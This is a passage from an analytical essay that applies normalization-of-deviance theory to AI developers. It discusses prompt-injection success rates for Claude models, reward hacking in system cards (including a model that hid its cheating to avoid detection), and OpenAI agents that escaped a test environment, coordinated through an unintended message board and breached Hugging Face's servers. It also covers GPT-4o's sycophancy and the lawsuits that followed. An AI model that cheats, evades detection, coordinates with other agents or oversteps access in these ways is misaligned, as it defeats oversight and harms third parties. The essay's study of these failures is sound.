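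In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry was normalizing this flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the core of his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that models do not follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker is involved, yet companies let their output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so the companies lower their guard or stop having a person check, because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

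Willison, who had worried about the same thing for some time, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm. In the 2026 agent breaches at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the agents went beyond their tasks on their own, without instructions planted by an attacker, so those breaches don't settle his question.

By Vaughan's account, a company resembles NASA if it carries out its security review of an agent, records the remaining risk and approves the launch, rather than skipping the review. Willison says her theory is about organizations that get away with ignoring safety protocols, which is close to the reading she rejected.

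Rehberger also infers what companies believe from the products they sell, but their public statements do not quite match that inference. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk. Companies that say this have not, at least in public, mistaken luck for security. They could still have come to feel safer than their own figures justify, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did.

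The original standard is also open to argument. In an older kind of injection attack, someone smuggles commands into a database query, and programmers learned to stop it by keeping commands and data apart. Microsoft's FIDES approach tries to do something similar for AI agents by controlling where information from untrusted sources can flow. If the standard is to stop injection attacks entirely, any success rate above zero is a departure. If the standard is that each model should resist attacks better than the last, Anthropic has mostly met it.

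The results below are for Anthropic's Opus models. The first results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from The Decoder's later article. Gray Swan is a security company that runs its own tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
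| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

In the table, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared directly. The other comparisons involve different tests, numbers of attempts and safeguards, so the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 does not show a collapse after Opus 4.5.

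The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had been independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have risen to 99% after 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, so some targets apparently resisted however many times attackers tried, while others were much weaker than the 4.7% rate suggests. A developer that published only the single-attempt rate would mislead readers, even though the rate was accurate.

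Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is good news, but this is also a run of successes. By the formula at the start of this section, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and that limit holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Attackers will look for ones that don't. If users respond to the result by letting their agents make payments without asking, the benefit of the improved model could disappear in practice, as happens with the protective measures in the review by Sedlar and colleagues.

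### Reward hacking from one system card to the next

Reward hacking doesn't require an attacker, and developers can see it during training. Anthropic included a chapter on it in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the tests used impossible coding tasks. Anthropic later found errors in the figures for these tasks, published the correct ones in August and corrected the card in September.

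In the same card, Anthropic explained how it decided to release the two models. Its safety framework required tests in three areas: cybersecurity, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results determined which safeguards each model needed. Anthropic did not mention reward hacking in that explanation, and it named no rate that would have led it to hold the models back.

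For weapons, Anthropic did have a fixed threshold. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed it, but could not rule that out, so it adopted the stricter safeguards. Anyone who wanted weaker safeguards would have had to show that they were enough, which reverses the burden of proof that Lund described at Thiokol.

Anthropic treated more ordinary flaws differently. In tests with plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 gave a harmful response 1.57% of the time, compared with 1.04% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the increase partly to Opus 4's greater ability in biology. The new safeguards blocked the harmful biology answers and brought the rate down to 1.24%, which Anthropic described as well within the margin of error of the older model. That explanation is probably correct, but Anthropic was using Sonnet 3.7's score as the standard for an acceptable rate.

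It was unclear whether one behaviour of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a flaw. In a customer-service test, the rules forbade the model to make a certain kind of change for a customer, and it found an indirect way to make the change. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called it "creative problem solving" in its announcement and said that testers and customers had praised the model for this quality. It also acknowledged that such behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Mowshowitz quotes both passages in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

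This case resembles normalization in that an unexpected result did no harm and was given a new label. However, Anthropic had also checked whether it could control the behaviour. When the testers stated explicitly that the rule covered every route to the change, the model stopped exploiting the loophole, which was a clearer test result than any NASA had for the O-rings.

The system card for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, included another investigation of reward hacking. The card for Mythos Preview followed two months later. According to *Reward Hacking*, an independent summary of that card's findings, Anthropic compared the model before and after the later stage of training and found that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misaligned behaviour, by 0.35 on the measure it used. Anthropic traced at least some of the effects of this training to particular data that had rewarded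 related behaviour. In one case the model reasoned about how to avoid detection, then submitted a less suspicious answer instead of a near-perfect one that it had obviously cheated to get.

This comparison was unusual because it measured the model against its own earlier state. In most of the 2026 cards, Anthropic described overall alignment by reference to other Claude models:

| Anthropic's card for | Result | Compared with |
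| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Roughly comparable behaviour | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | Better on most alignment measures | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | Best overall in an automated audit of behaviour | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse in the automated audit | An earlier Opus model |

These results cover many kinds of behaviour, so reward hacking could have moved in a different direction from the total. Repeated comparisons like these can also miss a gradual decline. If each model were 5% worse than the last and still passed as "roughly comparable", the tenth in the series would be 63% worse than the starting point, though no single card would have reported a large decline. The comparisons would not prevent this, but it has not happened with Anthropic's models. Most of the comparisons show an improvement, and the company reported the regressions.

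A model can behave better than earlier ones and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by a significant margin", but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and people use it for more things. If reckless actions fell from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 4,000 while the number of tasks grew tenfold, there would be two and a half times as many reckless actions.

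### Drift or learning

A more favourable view is that a developer that releases an imperfect model is running a series of small, recoverable experiments. Software companies have always released flawed products, learned from the failures and issued corrections, and they could not have learned most of those lessons in a laboratory. On this view, a developer that waited for perfection would learn less and might end up less safe. OpenAI made a correction of this kind in 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

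The prompt-injection results support this view. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks succeeded 64% less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 was more resistant, partly based on a new benchmark, and that Mythos 5.1 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark. VentureBeat wrote that for years nobody had put numbers on the risk, and that security teams had treated it as theoretical. Publishing success rates by setting and number of attempts makes a flaw harder to overlook, because customers and rivals can see if it gets worse.

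AI developers can also attack a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas NASA had to infer safety from a short run of uneventful flights. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts per model in its tests of harmful requests alone. With that many trials, a failure rate of one in 100 is easy to measure.

But NASA's engineers thought they were learning too. They kept adjusting the joint and their predictions, yet the damage became more common. A fix is evidence of learning if the failure then becomes rarer in conditions like those in which the product will be used. Fixes for prompt injection meet that standard so far, although any increase in the attacks agents encounter would offset some of the gain, and a 2.75-fold increase would cancel the whole improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

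Reward hacking is a harder case for the optimists, who expect developers to learn about large failures from small ones. After its models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance, and that it still struggled to identify the most concerning behaviour before release. It said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove the training tasks that encouraged misbehaviour, which suggests it still saw reward hacking as a problem. But developers may not learn enough from small failures if the worst behaviour does not appear in testing.

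The learning argument also depends on failures staying small. A sycophantic chatbot can be withdrawn in days, but the theft of a file or a payment to a criminal may be irreversible, and developers have been giving their agents more access to files and money. Before widening that access, a developer could announce the highest rate of successful attacks it would accept after, say, 100 attempts, and publish the result whether or not the model stayed within that limit.

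## How warnings failed to reach decision-makers at OpenAI in 2026

A company can learn from a small failure only if the people who notice it tell someone with the power to act. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About six weeks earlier, one team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. Two weeks before the break-in, security staff had traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue.

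The incident happened during an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part. Because this was not a product release, the incident can't show how OpenAI decides to release a model, but it does show what happened to a series of warnings inside an AI company.

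In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who knew what

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and a summary it released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The "message board" was a place where agents working on separate tasks left each other notes, which OpenAI had not intended.

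| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the hacking evaluation, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
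| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | They resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an attacker had broken in | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
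| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "knew in late May". OpenAI attributes the May observation to "an internal team" and says the leaders handling the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board. Both accounts can be accurate, because one team can know something that the company's decision-makers don't.

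By 27 June, the responders had identified the message board themselves. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed. This failure is harder to understand because the two groups seem to have worked in the same part of the company.

In July the responders treated the compromise as a break-in to a server. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but by the end of 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents had regained internet access and started another. They entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public announcement and did not suspect its own agents until 20 July.

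Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had set. The earlier warnings came before that period. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers blame their outspokenness or their contact with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

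### What matches NASA and what is missing

The scattered knowledge fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, since OpenAI has not suggested that anyone hid the message board. The May observation resembles the discovery of O-ring erosion after the second shuttle flight, which nobody reported at the next senior review.

A company can underestimate a risk when nobody puts such discoveries together. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff start with a 5% suspicion that agents are escaping their test environments systematically, and that each of the three discoveries is four times as likely if they are. A team that knows of one discovery should raise its estimate to about 17%, while someone who knows of all three should raise it to about 77%, provided the discoveries are independent. If the company's policy were to stop testing at 50%, the combined evidence would be enough to stop, but no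 team that knew of only one discovery would realize it.

Specialization probably made this worse. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will look for the vulnerability and close it, while a researcher who studies how models misbehave might ask why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities and whether they would find another. The July fix dealt only with the vulnerability. NASA's stronger leak test after flight 51-B was similarly narrow.

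But Vaughan's account of Challenger also depends on a long series of formal decisions to accept the damage. OpenAI's account contains only two comparable decisions, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, and implies that the restart went ahead because responders had closed the weaknesses they knew about.

It is also unclear who had the authority to make either decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were ambiguous. At NASA, investigators could find out who had signed each waiver.

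There is also no sign that OpenAI relaxed a limit, as NASA did with its limit on erosion. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have argued in June that agents had reached the internet in May without doing harm, and they could hardly have argued this if they didn't know what had happened in May.

At NASA, structural secrecy kept senior officials from questioning a belief that the people working on the boosters already shared. At OpenAI, it appears to have kept every group from learning enough about the escapes to form a shared belief about them. That is a failure to pass on a warning, which can happen without normalization of deviance.

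If normalization played a part, staff may have grown used to cheating in general. OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem and notes that finding a shortcut is sometimes what a user wants. The team that saw agents on the internet in May might have taken this for more reward hacking. OpenAI's later review found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. But OpenAI measured that increase only after the incident, so it is poor evidence that staff had grown used to the probing.

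### An ordinary mistake in a new situation

A simpler explanation is that competent people misjudged something they had never seen before. OpenAI considers this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization. The agents also exploited previously unknown weaknesses in an environment OpenAI had tested.

The alert of 27 June was probably ambiguous too. A test in which models try to hack software will produce suspicious activity even when it goes well, so staff who traced the alert to the test may have thought that explained it. An alert also stands out less if staff receive dozens like it, and an investigator would want to know how many they handled that month. On 5 July the responders took the problem seriously, shutting down the service within a day and reporting the weakness to the company that made the software.

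A second review at OpenAI would probably have helped, even though repeated reviews did not prevent disaster at NASA. A responder who had read the May and June findings together would have had good reason to keep the evaluations switched off.

However, the novelty of a problem becomes a weaker excuse with each warning. Booth notes that researchers had long worried about losing control of a model, and by 5 July the agents' unexpected behaviour had been going on for weeks. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the security team "very clearly knew" what the agents were doing to the shared service and still did not add monitoring. This criticism is fair when applied to the restart on 7 July.

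OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic if OpenAI has tuned the monitors to what it now knows to look for. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" prompted a faster response, but wrote in the summary that they "should have".

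### Reduced safeguards and an unheeded warning

OpenAI knowingly accepted one risk by running the evaluation without the safeguards it uses in its products. A filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack, and the company needs to know that before choosing protections for a release. OpenAI relied instead on an isolated test environment, and it expected the models to attempt dangerous things, but only inside that environment.

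OpenAI found that its production set-up could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the evaluation. It created the test that produced this figure only after the incident, so nobody could have considered the figure when planning the evaluation.

The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, since a monitor that only alerts staff does not stop a model from showing what it can do. A New York Times article, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company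 added no further security measures.

Structural secrecy can't explain this exchange, because the warning reached senior management. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, considers it a plain case of greed and compares it to the Ford Pinto scandal. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

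The emails are the best evidence for amoral calculation in this case because they show that executives put speed ahead of a safeguard. They don't prove amoral calculation, because they don't show what the executives thought would happen without the safeguard. If the employees wrote months before July, they may have done so before anyone had seen an agent reach the internet, in which case they were warning about a gap in oversight, not an escape.

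The incident was also expensive for OpenAI, which paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security work, with what it called "significant cost and delays". Monitoring the evaluations would almost certainly have been cheaper. Even a selfish executive who believed the warning should have paid for the monitors, so the executives probably did not believe it or did not think about it for long. A release date gives people a reason to doubt a warning, so this may have been motivated reasoning.

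David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn and made a broader criticism. In an essay quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". If he is right, executives knowingly accepted that something would go wrong from time to time, but they had no particular accident in mind, so the risk was too vague to weigh against a gain. Trial and error also requires the company to notice its errors, and in this case OpenAI had left its monitors off and heard about the breach from the victim.

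It matters whether the executives who answered the emails were also involved in restarting the tests on 7 July, because if they were, they resumed testing after a serious compromise, knowing their own staff considered the monitoring inadequate. 杨's summary cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, but it does not identify who replied to the emails. Investigators may find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents.

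## Two explanations of the GPT-4o releases

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were part of an internal test, GPT-4o was a product. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, and it became the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Lawyers suing OpenAI treat the launch and the update as parts of one story, but the evidence differs. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the update, while the most serious claims about the launch come from the plaintiffs.

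### How OpenAI tested the April 2025 update

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company builds an update. Engineers combine many small, separately tested changes. During training, *reward signals* score the model's answers. Different signals reflect whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

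The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

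The finished update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific result |
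| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks was designed to measure sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" (Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

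OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, citing the positive response from trial users, but called the launch "the wrong call" in its post-mortem. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

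OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Until then it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good, which would give a tester's unease more weight than it had in April. Other changes included sycophancy evaluations and an optional early-testing phase. That July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

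### Daily visits and a Slack channel

OpenAI's post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" in its general description of user trials. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of what this trial measured. The New York Times published the investigation in November 2025, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people who tried the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

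OpenAI had some reason to doubt that interpretation. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a rise in daily visits could be a bad sign.

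OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never entered the formal test record. If the employees are right, sycophancy was a known flaw before the release, even though nobody had measured it.

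In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received a different kind of warning, in emails from people describing extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to investigate. The emails concerned earlier versions of the model, and the Times does not report that anyone connected them with HH. At the time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

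Evidence of the general danger dates back to 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance, and told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This makes it hard to believe that the whole problem took the company by surprise, but a 2020 warning about emotionally vulnerable users does not show that OpenAI foresaw the problems with one particular update in 2025.

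### Numbers against unease

The April release looks more like a sincere misjudgement than a calculation under the tests drawn from the Challenger dispute. No private message has come to light showing that anyone at OpenAI expected the update to hurt people. OpenAI does not appear to have broken its own release rules, because sycophancy was not yet grounds for stopping an update. The company also had little to gain from a release that users would hate, and users started complaining right away.

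The return rate is the best evidence for amoral calculation. If managers understood that flattery was bringing people back, and released HH for that reason, they were trading users' interests for growth. But they may have misread their own measure and taken the extra visits as proof that the model was more useful. On the day of the release, Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's personality, the aspect Model Behavior had doubts about. The Times does not report whether he had heard about those doubts.

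Structural secrecy explains only part of the decision. The research on emotional reliance never reached the release process, but OpenAI says it weighed the testers' unease against the results of the user trial.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its experts. NASA's managers made a similar choice when Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the cold. In both cases, the people urging caution relied mainly on experience and observation, and the organization expected them to show that this evidence outweighed the figures.

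However, Thiokol's engineers formally recommended against launching, whereas OpenAI's post-mortem mentions only testers who thought something was off. NASA also had very little data on how the joints behaved in the cold. OpenAI had plenty of data on HH, but the flaw itself could have improved the results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in five is badly sycophantic. Expert testers complain about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 10% of the others. User trials go well for 90% of the sycophantic updates, because people enjoy flattery, and for 60% of the others. A complaint raises the probability that an update is badly sycophantic from 20% to 60%. If the user trial then goes well, the probability rises to 69%, provided the two results are otherwise independent. So the good trial that OpenAI treated as a reason to discount the testers' complaint may have been weak evidence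 that the complaint was right.

OpenAI released and withdrew this single update within a week, and the post-mortem doesn't describe a long series of accepted anomalies like NASA's. But there are hints of a shorter series. Altman wrote after the HH episode that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", so the problem had begun before April.

OpenAI could find out how long the drift had lasted by running the same sycophancy test on every version of GPT-4o since its launch. OpenAI made five major updates in the model's first year, according to its post-mortem. If the sycophancy score rose a little with each update, and staff had compared each version only with the one before, that would look like normalization. If the score barely moved until March or April, an ordinary mistake in training would be the simpler explanation.

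### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March and one of the updates Altman had just described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The choice of GG is a clearer case of a company knowingly keeping a flawed model than the release of HH, because OpenAI already knew about the flaw when it chose GG.

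In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG, the restored version, as having "more balanced responses". GG was presumably more balanced than HH, but the comparison made it look better than it was. A NASA engineer who judged new damage against the worst previous flight would have made the same mistake.

OpenAI also accepted a known flaw in exchange for better performance, which isn't necessarily amoral. Altman's word "annoying" suggests that he thought of sycophancy mainly as an irritation. If so, he saw little harm to weigh against the better performance. But in its post-mortem, published days later, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. After that, the company could not claim to be unaware of the danger, though it may have thought that GG was mild enough to be safe.

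GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. The return to GG may therefore have mattered more than the update that received the blame.

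OpenAI estimated the size of the problem only after it had released GPT-5. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be equivalent to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. With that many users, a company can honestly describe hundreds of thousands of people as a very small percentage. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the signs.

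Commercial pressure continued after the safer model came out. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, although OpenAI had learned in April that visits could rise even when a model had a serious flaw. Whether this goal was reckless depends on what other checks OpenAI had added by then.

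### The claim that OpenAI cut testing short in May 2024

On 6 November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide, and three came from survivors who said ChatGPT had harmed them. The claims included wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the two groups, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and that the company had purposely compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google's Gemini.

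A later suit sets out the same allegation in more detail. Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025 after confiding in GPT-4o for months. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on Carrier's behalf, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman ordered a launch on 13 May after learning that Google would present its model on the 14th. He allegedly overruled the safety team when it asked for more time. The complaint contrasts GPT-4o's one week of testing with more than six months for GPT-4, an earlier model. It also cites an unnamed employee who said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

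If a court finds these allegations true, they would be stronger evidence of calculation than anything known about the April update. They would show that Altman moved the release date for commercial reasons and rejected a direct request from the people responsible for safety. The complaint also cites a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. An executive who knew this and still allowed only a week of testing would have known that the tests could miss something similar. That might amount to wilful blindness, even if the executive had no particular harm in mind.

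Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it appears. The complaint applies a tester's words "reckless" and "recipe for disaster" to GPT-4o, but they come from a Financial Times article published in April 2025, eleven months after the launch. Georgetown Law lists that article among reports of cuts to safety testing in the months before the April 2025 update, so the tester may have been talking about other models. In describing the resignations after the launch, the lawyers also write that Altman had "infuriated" the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, by rushing launches, but their source is a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out. They also credit the early launch with raising OpenAI's value from $86 billion to $300 billion, although that increase took more than a year and could have had many other causes.

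A bigger problem is that shorter testing may not explain the sycophancy. The complaint's account of the launch describes a dispute about time but quotes no warning from before 13 May 2024 that the model flattered people. A year later, OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy, by its own admission. Six more months of its usual evaluations might therefore have missed the flaw, although longer hands-on use could have exposed it.

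The complaint also describes ChatGPT as responding appropriately to Alice Carrier throughout 2024, mostly after GPT-4o had become the default, until later updates changed its behaviour. By that account, the decisions made in 2025 affected her most, including the choice of GG, since she died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew HH.

The lawyers look for a pattern in Altman's conduct before GPT-4o. They cite testimony from a 2026 trial between Altman and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. By their account, the former board member Helen Toner testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. If Altman knew that review was compulsory, skipping it would be a knowing breach, which distinguishes calculation from normalization, although it would not show that he did the same with GPT-4o.

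### Florida's suit and the state of the cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in what its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the first such case led by a state. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and put speed and commercial gain ahead of safety. Uthmeier also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. To prove concealment, Florida would have to produce those warnings and compare them with what OpenAI was telling the public, which is also the most direct test for amoral calculation.

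OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. But a federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Two weeks later Florida asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

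Eight more states filed suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI, however, attributes the sycophancy to a mistake in weighting its reward signals.

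A California judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 of the private suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By a hearing in July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

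When the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It wrote that its "top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In separate suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. None of these responses shows how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launching it or why.

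### Records that could settle the question

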